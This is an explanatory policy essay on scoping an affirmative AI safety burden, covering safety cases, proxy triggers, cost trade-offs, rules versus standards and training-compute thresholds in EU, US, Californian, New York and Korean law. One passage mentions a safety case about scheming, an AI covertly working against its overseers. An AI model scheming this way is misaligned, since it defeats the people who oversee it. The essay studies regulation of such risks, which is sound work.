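# Which AI Systems Should Have to Be Proven Safe: Defining the Scope of an Affirmative Safety Burden

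## What an affirmative safety burden is, and why its scope must be defined

An affirmative safety burden is a duty on the developer of an AI system to show, with evidence, that the system's risk is below a set level before taking a step such as training it, using it inside the company or releasing it to the public. Without this duty, the developer may go ahead by default, and a regulator who wants to stop it has to show that the system is dangerous. Nuclear and aviation regulators have long used such burdens. For AI the idea is still mostly a proposal, and any law that adopted it would have to say which systems it covers.

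### What the developer would have to show

*Affirmative safety* (Wasil, Clymer and colleagues, 2024) divides the work between regulator and developer. The regulator names the categories of risk that matter and sets an acceptable probability for each. The developer must then give the regulator evidence that its activities keep the risk below that probability. The paper's example thresholds are 1 in 100,000 for biological weapons, cyberattacks and loss of human control over AI; 1 in 10,000 for misinformation and discrimination; and 1 in 1,000 for economic shock and concentration of power.

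Wasil and colleagues offer these numbers only as illustrations, and their table gives no time period for them. A limit of one in 100,000 per year is a different duty from one in 100,000 over a model's lifetime. Older industries state the unit. US reactor designs must show an expected frequency of core damage below once in 10,000 years, as Wasil and colleagues note. The US aviation limit for failures that would prevent a safe flight and landing is one in a billion per flight-hour, as Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung report in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024).

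The evidence would start with how the model responds when testers, including hostile ones, try many kinds of input. Wasil and colleagues add evidence about the model's inner workings and how the developer built it, ideally including mathematical proofs. The developer would also have to provide evidence about its own organisation, for example that the model would be hard to steal. Much of this evidence did not exist in 2024. Wasil and colleagues conceded that research into the inner workings of models had not yet produced a finding that could meaningfully strengthen a safety argument, and that formal guarantees for the most advanced systems were rare. This matters for scope because applying the burden to a system when nobody knows how to meet it comes close to banning that system.

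Such evidence is usually presented in a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a given system is safe enough in a given setting. Buhl, Sett and colleagues (2024), in *Safety cases for frontier AI*, divide it into objectives, arguments, evidence and the conditions under which the argument holds. In their sketch of a safety case for a frontier system (one of the most capable general-purpose systems of its day), the objective is that the system has less than a 1 in 10 million chance per year of causing an event that kills 1,000 or more people. The reader of a safety case assumes the system is unsafe unless the argument convinces them otherwise. Some critics think the method creates false assurance. Buhl and colleagues acknowledge that there is little empirical evidence that it works, though practitioners mostly consider it effective.

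*Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (2025), a legal paper, argues that the developer should carry the burden because the party that creates a threat tends to hold most of the information about it. The paper takes this reasoning from Judge Weeramantry's dissent in the *Nuclear Tests* proceedings between New Zealand and France. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) makes the same argument, but adds the condition that the state must have enough expertise of its own to check what developers claim.

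Proposals before American lawmakers place the burden differently. In September 2026, Senate negotiators were discussing whether to let the commerce secretary request proof that developers take reasonable precautions, according to Reuters' *US senators weigh requiring AI giants to commit to preventing catastrophe* (2026). That would go part of the way towards an affirmative burden. A draft bill from Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, would instead require the government to justify halting a model. According to Reuters' *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*, developers would have to test their models and open them to independent evaluators, but the Commerce Department would have to go to a federal judge to halt one. A halt would be possible only if the model threatened, foreseeably and soon, to cause over $1 billion in damage or to leave more than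 50 people dead or seriously hurt. A model whose dangers nobody understands would therefore stay on the market under this draft, whereas an affirmative burden would keep it off.

### Which developers would have to show it

Wasil and colleagues describe the systems their approach would cover as "highly capable AI systems that present societal-scale risks", and they use "advanced", "high-consequence" and "high-risk" more or less interchangeably for them. They would include powerful general-purpose systems, certain frontier models, and the "dual-use foundation models" of President Biden's 2023 executive order, which they quote as describing models that pose a serious risk to security, the economy or public health. In their conclusion, they add high-risk systems in sensitive domains.

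A company could read all of this and still not know whether it has to file anything. The descriptions also cover different systems. The list of risks includes discrimination in hiring, which a modest program that ranks CVs can cause, but the definition covers only highly capable systems. This mismatch is a small fault in a paper about what good evidence looks like, but a statute would have to resolve it.

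The scope of the duty is a separate question from its content, because the same requirement can cover more or fewer systems. A law could require companies to show that the risk is below 1 in 100,000 whether it applies to five of them or fifty thousand. If the scope is too wide, the law covers systems that pose no serious risk (over-inclusion). For example, a shop that forecasts its sales with a spreadsheet is running a statistical model, which a loosely worded law could count as AI. The shop's safety case would then have to argue that a sales forecast cannot help anyone build a pathogen. If the scope is too narrow, the law misses systems that do pose a serious risk (under-inclusion), and a stricter standard of proof doesn't help because nobody has to meet it for those systems.

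The number of systems affects how much risk a regulator should allow from each, because a limit that looks strict for one model may be too lax for a whole industry. Suppose the limit of 1 in 100,000 applies to each system separately, and the risks are independent. Ten systems right at the limit then carry a combined risk of about 1 in 10,000, and a thousand carry about 1 in 100.

### The circularity problem

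The natural rule, covering only dangerous systems, requires knowing beforehand which systems are dangerous. Finding that out is much of the purpose of a safety case.

The overlap is easiest to see in the simplest kind of safety case. *Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024) sorts the arguments a developer can make into four families: the system is unable to cause a catastrophe; the controls around it prevent it from causing one; it could cause one but reliably will not; or trustworthy AI advisers vouch for it. An argument from inability goes roughly like this.

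1. A red team, testers who play the attacker, works out how users or the AI itself could cause an unacceptable outcome if nothing restrained the system.
2. The team designs proxy tasks, chosen so that a system that fails at them could not carry out those strategies either.
3. The developer trains the system further on the proxy tasks, to make sure that a failure reflects a real lack of ability, and the system still fails.
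4. The developer argues that the system will stay incapable for as long as it is in use, and that the red team was about as inventive as real attackers would be.

The last claim is hard to support, because outsiders may combine the model with software that the red team never thought of.

A developer may believe that its system is harmless and therefore outside the law. To establish this properly, it would have to go through all four steps, which would produce a safety case, so qualifying for the exemption would take as much work as complying. This situation is not rare. Buhl and colleagues expected in 2024 that safety cases for the systems of the time could rest on this kind of argument.

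Guessing which systems the burden should cover is unreliable, because even developers often find it difficult to predict how and why general-purpose models acquire new capabilities, according to the International AI Safety Report 2026, quoted in Computer Weekly's *Second ever international AI safety report published*. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), written by experts at Governor Gavin Newsom's request, cites earlier AI policy in New York as a warning that a rule may achieve little where companies alone decide whether it applies to them.

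A regulator could partly avoid this circularity by first requiring a short battery of tests, which would take less work than a full safety case. But deciding which systems must take those tests raises the same problem one step earlier.

### Proxies

Regulators avoid this circularity by using proxies, which are easily observed facts that correlate with the danger. US banking law, for example, applies closer supervision to banks with at least $250 billion in assets, without requiring proof that a particular bank's failure would shake the financial system. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* cites this threshold as one of several examples. Because risk mostly varies by degrees, a bank just below the threshold is hardly safer than one just above it, and every proxy will misclassify some cases near its cutoff.

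Correlation with danger is only part of what a lawmaker needs from a proxy. The California group also considers how early a fact becomes available, whether people agree on how to measure it, and whether an outsider can check it. These qualities tend to pull against accuracy. Koessler and colleagues compare three quantities on which a rule could set a threshold:

| Quantity | What speaks for it | What speaks against it |
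|---|---|---|
| Computation that went into training | Easy to measure, and to forecast early in development | A very imperfect proxy for risk |
| Capabilities of the model | A better proxy, and easier to evaluate than risk itself | Leaves out who will use the model and how well society can defend itself |
| Estimated risk | The quantity that the law cares about | Estimates are still highly unreliable |

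They would use the first as a filter for closer scrutiny and the second as the main trigger for safety measures. The third would help decide where to set the second.

In 2024, California's legislature passed a version of this burden in SB 1047, which Governor Newsom vetoed. Part of the bill's test for a "covered model" was a training cost of $100 million. Developers would have had to assess whether a covered model was reasonably capable of causing or enabling critical harm, in the wording that *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* quotes. A developer could therefore tell that a model needed assessment without already knowing whether it was dangerous.

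Choosing a proxy also involves judging which harms count. *An Overview of the Risk-based Model of AI Governance* (2025) argues that risk categories such as "high" and "minimal" rest on value judgements that their proponents seldom acknowledge. A lawmaker who picks training cost as the proxy focuses on what the largest models can do, and much less on harms from a program that ranks CVs.

### What a rule can attach to

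A modern AI model is a very large set of numbers. Training adjusts those numbers, using large amounts of data, until the model performs well. Training compute is the total number of arithmetic steps, such as multiplying two numbers, needed to train a model. It is measured in floating-point operations (FLOP). The best-known legal thresholds for training compute are 10^25 FLOP in the EU and 10^26 FLOP in the 2023 US order.

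Inference is the use of a model after training to answer a question or carry out a task, and inference compute is the computation this requires. Developers have recently improved results by letting models compute for longer during inference, which measures of training compute do not include. A general-purpose AI model, as the EU AI Act uses the term, can perform a wide range of distinct tasks, such as drafting a contract and debugging a program. A narrow model does the specific job its developer trained it to do.

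A rule can apply to a model, to a system that adds an interface, filters, tools and permissions to the model, to a use such as deciding who gets a loan, or to a company. The choice matters because showing that one of these is safe does not always show that another is. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) describes a trial in which a customer, RobotCorp, tried to build on a safety case from Google DeepMind. The conclusion of that case was that scheming, in which an AI covertly works against its overseers, could not lead to severe harm in Google's internal deployments. This conclusion relied on Google's own oversight, which a customer does not acquire with the model.

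A harmless model can also become dangerous when somebody gives it new tools. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) therefore sets no fixed compute threshold and treats the frontier as changing with tools, permissions and operating environments. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) counts both models and systems as frontier AI if their general performance is within a year of the state of the art.

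The fact that brings something under the burden is the trigger, and whatever has met a trigger is a covered system. Laws and proposals offer six main candidates:

- Training compute covers a model once its training has taken more than a stated number of FLOP.
- Measured capabilities cover a model that does well enough on tests of dangerous abilities, such as finding holes in software.
- The field of use covers a system because of the job it does, for instance in hiring or criminal justice.
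- Autonomy covers a system that can act at length without a person approving each step.
- Company size covers a developer by its staff, revenue or spending, as in Anthropic's 2026 policy framework, which Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) summarises as reaching firms that train very large models and either earn over $500 million a year from AI or spend over $1 billion on AI research.
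- The number of users covers a product on which many people depend, as the EU's Digital Services Act does for online platforms with 45 million monthly users in the EU.

### Lighter duties on the same triggers

Most AI laws now in force use these triggers to impose requirements that fall short of proving safety. The EU AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk (its term for large-scale risk specific to the most capable models) to evaluate their models, assess and mitigate the risks, report serious incidents and maintain adequate cybersecurity. California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act requires large developers to publish their safety frameworks. OpenAI (2026) explains how its practices line up with both laws, and OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* adopts the two legal definitions of which models count. Neither law requires a regulator to agree that the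 risk is low enough before a model is released.

The EU's rules for high-risk AI systems, which are systems intended for use in a listed sensitive field or a regulated product, come closer to an affirmative safety burden. *AI Act for the Working Programmer* (2024) lists what a provider must have in place before sale, including risk management, documentation, human oversight and a conformity assessment, which for some systems involves an outside body. The Act also calls for an acceptable level of remaining risk but sets no numerical limit. The EU has since postponed these duties, so there is little experience with them.

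Experience with the lighter regimes can still show whether a triggering fact is measurable in practice, how often companies dispute it, and how quickly a threshold goes out of date. It cannot show where the threshold for a heavier duty belongs. A company wrongly covered by a reporting rule loses some staff time, but under an affirmative burden it may lose a product launch, so it has far more reason to stay just below the threshold. *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024) proposes using training compute only as an initial filter and basing most requirements on other grounds. Koessler and colleagues praise the EU Act and the 2023 US order for using compute mainly as such a filter, and they reject compute as a test of whether a risky activity may go ahead.

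## The costs of covering too much or too little

Like a medical screening test, a trigger can be judged by its sensitivity (the share of dangerous models it covers) and its specificity (the share of harmless models it leaves out). Lowering a threshold usually raises sensitivity but reduces specificity, because it brings in both dangerous and harmless models.

One tempting way to choose a threshold is to look for the point where sensitivity and specificity add up to the most. *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions* (2024), a guide to judging diagnostic software, rejects this method because it treats the two errors as equally bad, which they almost never are in medicine. The threshold should depend on what each error costs. For an AI law, a lawmaker can write those costs as a sum:

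**Total cost = (systems covered × cost of the burden) + (dangerous systems missed × expected harm of a miss)**

The cost of the burden includes preparing a safety case, the delay, and the lost value of products that never launch. Expected harm is the size of a harm multiplied by its probability, so a one-in-ten chance of losing 5,000 units is an expected harm of 500 units.

### A worked example

Suppose that 5 of 100 models are dangerous (all numbers in this example are invented). A low threshold covers all 5 dangerous models and 45 harmless ones, so its sensitivity is 100% and its specificity is about 53%. A high threshold covers 3 dangerous models and 7 harmless ones, so its sensitivity is 60% and its specificity is about 93%. Each dangerous model that is not covered causes a loss of 500 units.

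If the burden costs 10 units per model, the low line costs 50 × 10 = 500. The high line costs 100 in burdens plus 1,000 for the two models it misses, or 1,100 in total, so the low line is better. If the burden costs 50 units per model, the low line costs 2,500 and the high line costs 500 + 1,000 = 1,500. The high line is now better, even though the models are just as dangerous as before.

The two lines differ over 40 models, 2 of them dangerous, or 19 harmless models for each dangerous one. Covering all 40 prevents 1,000 units of harm, so it is worthwhile only if the burden is less than 25 units per model, one-twentieth of the harm from missing one dangerous model. Medicine uses the same arithmetic. The guide to diagnostic software equates treating everyone whose risk is above 5% with accepting up to 19 false alarms for each real case. In the invented example, a burden of 10 would justify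 covering up to 49 harmless models for each dangerous one, and a burden of 50 would justify up to 9.

A regulator could also run a cheap test on every model that crosses the line and impose the burden only on those the test flags. Suppose the regulator uses the low line, and the test costs 1 unit per model and flags 10 of the 50 models, 5 dangerous and 5 harmless.

| Design | Models bearing the burden | Dangerous models missed | Total cost, burden of 10 | Total cost, burden of 50 |
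|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low line | 50 | 0 | 500 | 2,500 |
| High line | 10 | 2 | 1,100 | 1,500 |
| Low line, then test | 10 | 0 | 150 | 550 |
| Low line, then test that misses one dangerous model | 9 | 1 | 640 | 1,000 |

With a perfect test, this design has by far the lowest total expense at either burden. If the test misses one dangerous model, the total at the light burden is 640, compared with 500 without any test. At the heavy burden, using the test still lowers the total. To beat the best single line, the test must catch about 86% of the dangerous models when the burden is 10, but only about 58% when it is 50. A lighter burden requires a better test because there is less expense to save.

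These figures depend heavily on the harm of a miss, which is the number a regulator knows least about. If a miss does 5,000 units of harm instead of 500, a single error by the test brings the two-step design's total to 5,500 at the heavy burden, more than twice the total for covering all 50 models. Relying on the test therefore makes sense only if somebody has measured how often it fails, and tests of dangerous capabilities have known weaknesses. A regulator could check the test by requiring full safety cases from a few randomly chosen models that passed.

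The formula also leaves out how companies respond to regulation. *The Limits of Thresholds*, a policy paper from the language model developer Cohere, warns that developers may game a compute threshold instead of reducing risk. They may also game tests. *Incentive Aware AI Regulations* (2026), a mathematical study of regulating providers who know more about their models than the regulator does, finds that some appealing requirements, such as a minimum accuracy for the worst-served group of users, let providers cheat by randomising.

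### Which error is worse

Much of the disagreement about where to draw the line is about how much harm comes from missing a dangerous model and how much from covering a harmless one. Those who most fear missing a dangerous model point to harm that nobody can reverse, such as the release of a pathogen. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* warns that powerful AI without safeguards could cause severe and sometimes irreversible harm, although it notes that experts disagree about the probability. A regulator who wrongly covers a harmless model can exempt it later, and *Frontier AI Auditing* suggests giving technically knowledgeable officials the power to grant such exemptions quickly.

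On this view, a lawmaker should set the threshold low and accept some waste. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* says that a compute threshold below the level of the leading models is the most cautious choice but may create unnecessary burdens. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025) argues that those burdens are smaller than critics claim. It says that documentation and risk assessment cost far less than substantive regulation, and that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind had already publicly committed to the most demanding of the practices it proposes. But this argument covers only duties to investigate and disclose. An affirmative safety burden is a substantive rule, because a developer who fails to meet it may not proceed, so by the paper's own comparison it would cost far more.

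Those who worry more about covering too much start with the benefits that would be lost through delay. The California group expects AI to bring advances in medicine, agriculture, clean technology and other fields. Losses from delay are hard to see because nobody can identify the patients a delayed model would have helped. They can also be irreversible, since exempting the model later would not help a patient who had already died.

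The burden also falls more heavily on small companies than on large ones, a difference that an average cost hides. *Incentive Aware AI Regulations* concedes that moving the burden of proof onto providers may make it more expensive to enter the market and strengthen well-funded incumbents. *Frontier AI Auditing* says that small startups that cannot manage even a basic audit might never launch their products. A safety case that costs a few million dollars is a minor expense for a company with billions in revenue but could put a company with twenty employees out of business.

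Covering too many systems can even cause reviewers to miss dangerous ones. Maldonado, in *AI's Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too*, an article for the Center for Data Innovation think tank, calls over-inclusion a "compliance tax" and says it makes an exceptional regime less targeted. In January 2026, *Frontier AI Auditing* put the specialised workforce for safety evaluation at probably only a few hundred full-time employees, and it warned that thresholds can encourage auditors to churn out poor work. The California group makes a similar point about reporting AI incidents, noting that overly broad criteria in other industries have buried important reports among trivial ones.

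The formula assumes that every dangerous model that bears the burden becomes safe or stays off the market. Suppose instead that the 50 safety cases in the invented example overwhelm the regulator, and it approves 2 of the 5 dangerous models. With a burden of 10, the low line's total cost is then 500 for the safety cases plus 1,000 for the two dangerous models, or 1,500, which is more than the high line's 1,100.

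Irreversible harm is a good reason to check many models, but a weaker reason to demand a full safety case from all of them. A simple first check uses little of the scarce expertise and is less likely to drive a small company out of the market. Lawmakers might also accept fewer false alarms for each biased hiring program they prevent than for each pathogen, because a court can partly compensate a rejected applicant.

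California's legislature changed which error it guarded against while considering SB 1047. *Legal Considerations for Defining “Frontier Model”*, from the Institute for Law & AI, compares two versions of the bill. The May 2024 version covered models trained with more than 10^26 FLOP, and also any model trained with enough compute to be expected to perform as well as a model trained with that much in 2024. The second criterion guarded against missing capable models as training became more efficient. After complaints that the bill would stifle innovation, lawmakers dropped that criterion and added a $100 million training-cost threshold that models also had to meet. The new version guarded against covering too many models as computing became cheaper.

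### Precise rules and open standards

A lawmaker who has chosen a balance between the two errors can write it into law as a rule or a standard. *Rules Versus Standards* (Kaplow 1992), an economic analysis of legal drafting, distinguishes the two by when the law's content is decided. A rule's content is decided before people act, while much of a standard's content is decided afterwards, when a court or regulator applies it. *General Characteristics of Rules* (Kaplow 1997) uses the example of water pollution, where a rule lists the substances that nobody may release, while a standard forbids releasing "hazardous" substances and leaves a court to decide later which ones those were.

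Rules usually take more work to write than standards but less to interpret and apply. People are also more likely to follow a rule if they can easily work out what it requires. In exchange for this certainty and easier enforcement, lawmakers accept that a rule written in advance will misclassify cases nobody foresaw.

President Biden's 2023 executive order contained both forms. Its general definition of a dual-use foundation model depended partly on how well a model performed, or could easily be modified to perform, at tasks that pose serious risks. Pending more detailed criteria from the Commerce Department, reporting duties applied to models trained with more than 10^26 operations, or 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequence data. The general definition is more directly related to the danger, but engineers could reasonably disagree about whether a model meets it, while a developer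 can check the interim rule with a calculation.

*Legal Considerations for Defining “Frontier Model”* points out that when a law's scope is unclear, some companies comply even though it does not apply to them, and others wrongly assume they are exempt and face penalties. The public pays for the resulting litigation and gets less protection. Kaplow adds that when it is expensive to find out how the law treats an activity, people with little to gain from it may give it up. A startup with a modest product is in that position, while a large developer will pay for the legal advice.

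A law can draw many distinctions or few, and Kaplow treats this precision as a separate choice from whether to use a rule or a standard. Tax codes are extremely detailed rules, while a jury applying an open standard may consider only a few facts. The order's lower threshold for biological models makes its rule slightly more precise. Extra precision is most valuable when the harm varies widely from case to case and information is easy to obtain. It is also more valuable when a decision controls future conduct, as in licensing, and an affirmative safety burden works much like a licence.

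*From Principles to Rules* (Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) recommends that regulators of frontier AI begin mostly with broad principles, closely supervise how developers apply them, and move towards specific rules as knowledge improves. Detailed rules written now could soon be out of date and encourage box-ticking. This recommendation concerns what developers must do, and it partly assumes that frontier developers can handle regulatory uncertainty. That assumption is less convincing when deciding who the law covers. A leading laboratory knows that it is covered and can discuss with the regulator what a principle requires, but a company near the edge may not know whether the law applies to it. A law could therefore use a precise rule for who must produce a safety case and a more open standard for what the case must show.

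### Criteria for choosing a threshold

*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* recommends starting with a law's purpose when choosing what a precise rule should measure. To protect startups, lawmakers can exempt companies with few employees or little revenue. To prevent the misuse of a dangerous ability, they can use the results of tests for that ability. For large-scale disruption, the report suggests measuring a model's impact on society. Arnold and Bernardo (2025), in *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group*, commend the working group for recognising that different policies merit different criteria for inclusion. They note that a law against algorithmic discrimination concerns a meaningfully different set of systems from other AI policies.

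The report then adds practical criteria, including measurability, which depends on how hard a quantity is to measure and whether people agree on a method. US law limits lead in children's products to 100 parts per million, and a laboratory can test for it. There is no comparably settled method for measuring dangerous AI abilities, and without one a law may stall while companies and officials argue about the measurements.

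Another criterion is whether outsiders can verify the result. They may be able to repeat a risk evaluation, but to check training compute they may need to monitor the computers the developer used. They may be unable to observe the size of a training dataset.

The California group also wants regulators to be able to change what a threshold measures, as well as its numerical cutoff. Changing the cutoff alone would not fix the threshold if the measure stopped tracking the danger.

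The remaining criterion is determination time, the point at which somebody can first know the quantity. A developer can estimate training compute while still drawing up a budget, but it can test the finished model only after development and see the model's effects on society only after release. Companies prepare better when they know early that a law will cover them, and some duties make no sense if they find out late. The report's example is rules on handling training data, which a developer can hardly follow if it learns only after release that they applied. A burden that begins before training must therefore depend on quantities the developer can estimate in advance, while one that begins before release can also use test results.

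## Training compute as a trigger

The EU, California, New York and South Korea all have laws or official rules with a threshold for training compute. Applying a threshold requires a way for developers to estimate the number of operations and a legal rule for which operations count. Deciding which operations count is harder than calculating the total.

### Estimating the number of operations

The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) set out two methods. The parameter method starts from the size of the model and the amount of training data. Parameters are the numbers that training adjusts, and developers measure text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For a large language model of the usual design:

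**Training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens**

The six is the approximate number of operations that training requires per parameter for each token. To process a token, the model performs two operations, multiplying a value by the parameter and adding the result to a running sum. Working out how to adjust the parameter afterwards takes about four more. The formula leaves out some work that grows with the length of the passage the model reads at once, but in large models this is usually a small part of the total.

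Meta trained Llama 3.1 405B, which has 405 billion parameters, on about 15.6 trillion tokens. At about 6 FLOP per parameter per token, that comes to about 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele, Heim and Sevilla, 2025) uses the same total. It is a study for the European Commission's Joint Research Centre and doesn't represent the Commission's position.

Training compute is harder to estimate for DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model, because it is a mixture-of-experts model, which contains many sub-networks and sends each token through only a few of them. DeepSeek-V3 has 671 billion parameters but uses only 37 billion for any one token. The formula estimates the operations the chips perform, so the smaller number is the right one to use. With 14.8 trillion training tokens, the calculation is 6 × 37 billion × 14.8 trillion, or about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP, which is below the EU's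 threshold of 10^25. Using all 671 billion parameters would give 6.0 × 10^25, which is eighteen times too high and above the threshold.

Training compute depends as much on the amount of data as on the size of the model. The Commission examined eight small models to set its lower threshold. One with 600 million parameters took 1.3 × 10^23 FLOP to train because its developer used 36 trillion tokens, while another with 3.8 billion parameters took only 7.5 × 10^22 FLOP.

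The hardware method starts from the computers instead:

**Training compute = chips × time × peak speed × utilisation**

Utilisation is the share of their peak speed that the chips reach in practice, which is below 100% because they spend part of the time waiting for data. Suppose 16,000 Nvidia H100 chips run for 70 days, or about 6 million seconds. The Commission takes the peak speed of an H100 as 989 trillion operations per second. At 40% utilisation, this hypothetical training run would use 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP, about the same as the training of Llama 3.1 405B.

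Utilisation is the input that outsiders are least likely to know. If the chips in the example reached 50%, the total would be 4.8 × 10^25, and at 30% it would be 2.9 × 10^25. The developer of one of the Commission's eight small models had published the number of chip-hours (370,000), but the Commission had to assume a utilisation of 50% to estimate the total at 6.5 × 10^23.

Erben and colleagues compared the two methods on 23 pairs of estimates and found that they differed by a factor of about 1.4 on average. They would require developers to report both estimates and would use the geometric mean, which is the square root of their product. If one method gives 8 × 10^24 and the other 1.12 × 10^25, the geometric mean is about 9.5 × 10^24, so the model falls below the EU threshold even though the second estimate is above it.

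The Commission is less strict and lets providers use any method they believe is accurate to within 30% of the reported figure, as long as they document their assumptions. If an estimate falls between about 7.7 × 10^24 and 1.4 × 10^25, the true total could therefore be on either side of the threshold. This hardly matters for most models, because the thresholds in different laws are at least a factor of ten apart. But it would matter a great deal to a company in that range if crossing the threshold meant having to prove a model safe before release. A statute imposing that burden should specify whether a model counts as over the threshold when the estimate is inconclusive.

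### What belongs in the total

Developers usually train a model in two stages. Pre-training is the long main run on a very large and varied dataset. Post-training is everything done afterwards to make the model more useful. It includes fine-tuning on selected examples and reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks, receives a score, and adjusts towards the attempts that scored well.

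The EU AI Act counts the "cumulative" computation used for training, and its recitals mention pre-training, fine-tuning and the generation of synthetic data, which is training data that an AI model has produced. The Commission interprets this to mean all computation that contributes to the model's capabilities, with some exceptions:

| Computation | In the EU total for the 10^25 threshold? |
|---|---|
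| Adjusting the model's parameters, in any stage of training | Yes |
| Generating synthetic data that is not public, including samples the developer throws away | Yes |
| Training earlier models whose parameters went into this one | Yes |
| Generating synthetic data that is publicly available | No |
| Experiments that only taught the developer's staff something | No |
| Training a separate model that scores the main model's answers | No |
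| Training a stronger model from whose outputs this one learned | No |
| Safety tests and other evaluations | No |

In the Commission's example, a developer that generates 100 synthetic samples and trains on the best 10 has to count the compute used to generate all 100, because it needed all of them to find those 10. Publicly available synthetic data is exempt because a developer may be unable to tell it apart from other public data.

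For the lower threshold of 10^23 FLOP, which helps decide whether a model is general-purpose, the Commission counts only the computation that directly adjusts the parameters. The same model can therefore have two different compute totals under one law.

Failed runs mostly don't count toward the compute total. The Commission excludes exploratory research and failed experiments with synthetic data if they improved the model only through what people learned from them. A training run that a developer abandons completely would presumably be exempt for the same reason. But a developer that uses the hardware method and adds up all its chip-hours will include this work unless it subtracts those hours, which is one reason the two methods can give different totals.

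These choices can greatly change the compute count for reinforcement learning. AlphaGo Zero, a Go program from Google DeepMind, learned by playing against itself. According to Erben and colleagues, choosing a move by searching through possible continuations took about 5.4 × 10^13 operations, while learning from that move took about 10^11. Counting only the operations used to adjust the parameters would have left out more than 99% of the total.

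Erben and colleagues count a computation if it adjusts the final model's parameters, or if it creates training material that depends on the model's current state. AlphaGo Zero's games meet the second condition because they would have been much less useful for training a different program. Synthetic data that could train any model would not count, even if the developer kept it private, whereas the Commission would count it. Neither approach is clearly better, since the Commission's captures more of the effort that went into a model, while that of Erben and colleagues avoids adding to one model's total the compute used to make a data set that ten others may also use.

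In their 2024 paper, also titled *Training Compute Thresholds*, Heim and Leonie Koessler recommend counting only the computation used in pre-training. They argue that the research linking computation to performance measured pre-training, and that including fine-tuning would mean repeatedly recalculating the total, because other companies often fine-tune a model many times after its release. They add that fine-tuning usually takes around 1% as much computation as pre-training, and that one of the highest shares they knew of was 14%.

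That last reason has weakened. It fits Llama 3.1 405B, since Erben and colleagues estimate that one part of the model's fine-tuning took about 1% as much compute as pre-training. But they also report that DeepSeek used about 20% of the compute for R1, its 2025 reasoning model, on post-training. Counting only pre-training would have left out that 20%, which gave the model much of its reasoning ability.

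Merging models creates the opposite problem. If a developer merges two models that each took 6 × 10^24 FLOP to train, the Commission counts the result as 1.2 × 10^25, above the EU threshold. Erben and colleagues note that the merged model's capabilities don't grow in proportion, so the rule may cover a model little better than either original.

### Compute thresholds in current law

| Instrument | Threshold | Effect of crossing it | Status in October 2026 |
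|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | More than 10^25 FLOP | The law presumes that a general-purpose model has systemic risk | In force; duties apply since August 2025 |
| European Commission guidelines | More than 10^23 FLOP, and the model generates language, or images or video from text | The Commission generally treats the model as general-purpose | In use, but not legally binding |
| US Executive Order 14110 | More than 10^26 operations | The developer had to report to the government | Revoked in January 2025 |
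| US Executive Order 14110, models trained mainly on biological sequences | More than 10^23 operations | Same reporting duties | Revoked in January 2025 |
| California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act | More than 10^26 operations | The model counts as a frontier model | In force since January 2026 |
| New York's RAISE Act | More than 10^26 operations | The model counts as a frontier model | Takes effect in January 2027 |
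| South Korea's decree under its AI Basic Act | At least 10^26 operations, plus further conditions | The developer must assess and reduce risks | In force since January 2026 |

The thresholds differ enough that the same model can be above one and below another. Llama 3.1 405B is nearly four times above the EU's 10^25 threshold but below the 10^26 threshold used by the two states and South Korea. DeepSeek-V3 is below all of these and exceeds only the Commission's 10^23 figure for general-purpose models. Under the two state laws, the heaviest duties also depend on company revenue.

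California's law counts compute used for fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and other material changes the developer makes later toward the total. The EU also counts post-training compute, but Heim and Koessler would not.

The EU can now enforce its threshold. Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) reports that the Commission has been able to fine providers of general-purpose models since 2 August 2026. The figure may change. LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026) reported that reviewing it was among the Commission's priorities for the year, based on an internal note seen by the news service MLex. In April, however, Bertuzzi's *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (2026) reported that the Commission had not committed to an update.

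The Commission's lower threshold of 10^23 FLOP is the more unusual design, because it combines compute with the kind of output and then allows exceptions. The Commission gives examples of models trained with 10^24 FLOP, ten times the threshold, that it would not treat as general-purpose:

- A speech transcription model produces text and so meets the written criterion, but transcription is a narrow task.
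- An image enlargement model does only one job.
- A weather model produces neither language nor images from text, so it fails the criterion from the start.

Conversely, a model trained with less than 10^23 FLOP counts as general-purpose if it can competently perform a wide range of tasks. The Commission expects both kinds of exception to be rare, so most companies can tell whether their model is general-purpose by calculating its training compute and checking what it produces.

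In January 2025, the U.S. Commerce Department also issued rules restricting the export of some trained models, mainly according to training compute. Within four months, after a change of administration, the department announced that it would withdraw the rules (Gupta and Reddie, 2026, *The LLM Mirage*).

### The case for compute as a first filter

Heim and Koessler make the fullest case for compute thresholds. Their argument about danger has three steps:

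1. More training compute lowers a model's loss, a measure of how badly it predicts the next piece of text. Researchers have found regular mathematical relationships between the two, known as scaling laws.
2. Models with a lower loss tend to be more capable.
3. More capable models tend to pose greater risks, partly because people can misuse their abilities and partly because more people rely on them, which raises the stakes if they fail.

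Each step is less certain than the one before, and Heim and Koessler call compute an even cruder proxy for the risk of large-scale harm than for capabilities. They prefer it as a first filter mainly because it is available much earlier than risk estimates, capability tests or user numbers. Compute is also hard to reduce without making the model worse, at least for a given design and training method.

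Large training runs need expensive chips and electricity, so a high compute threshold also mostly reaches companies that can afford to comply. This becomes less true as the price of computing falls, which California's legislators recognised when they added a cost test to SB 1047.

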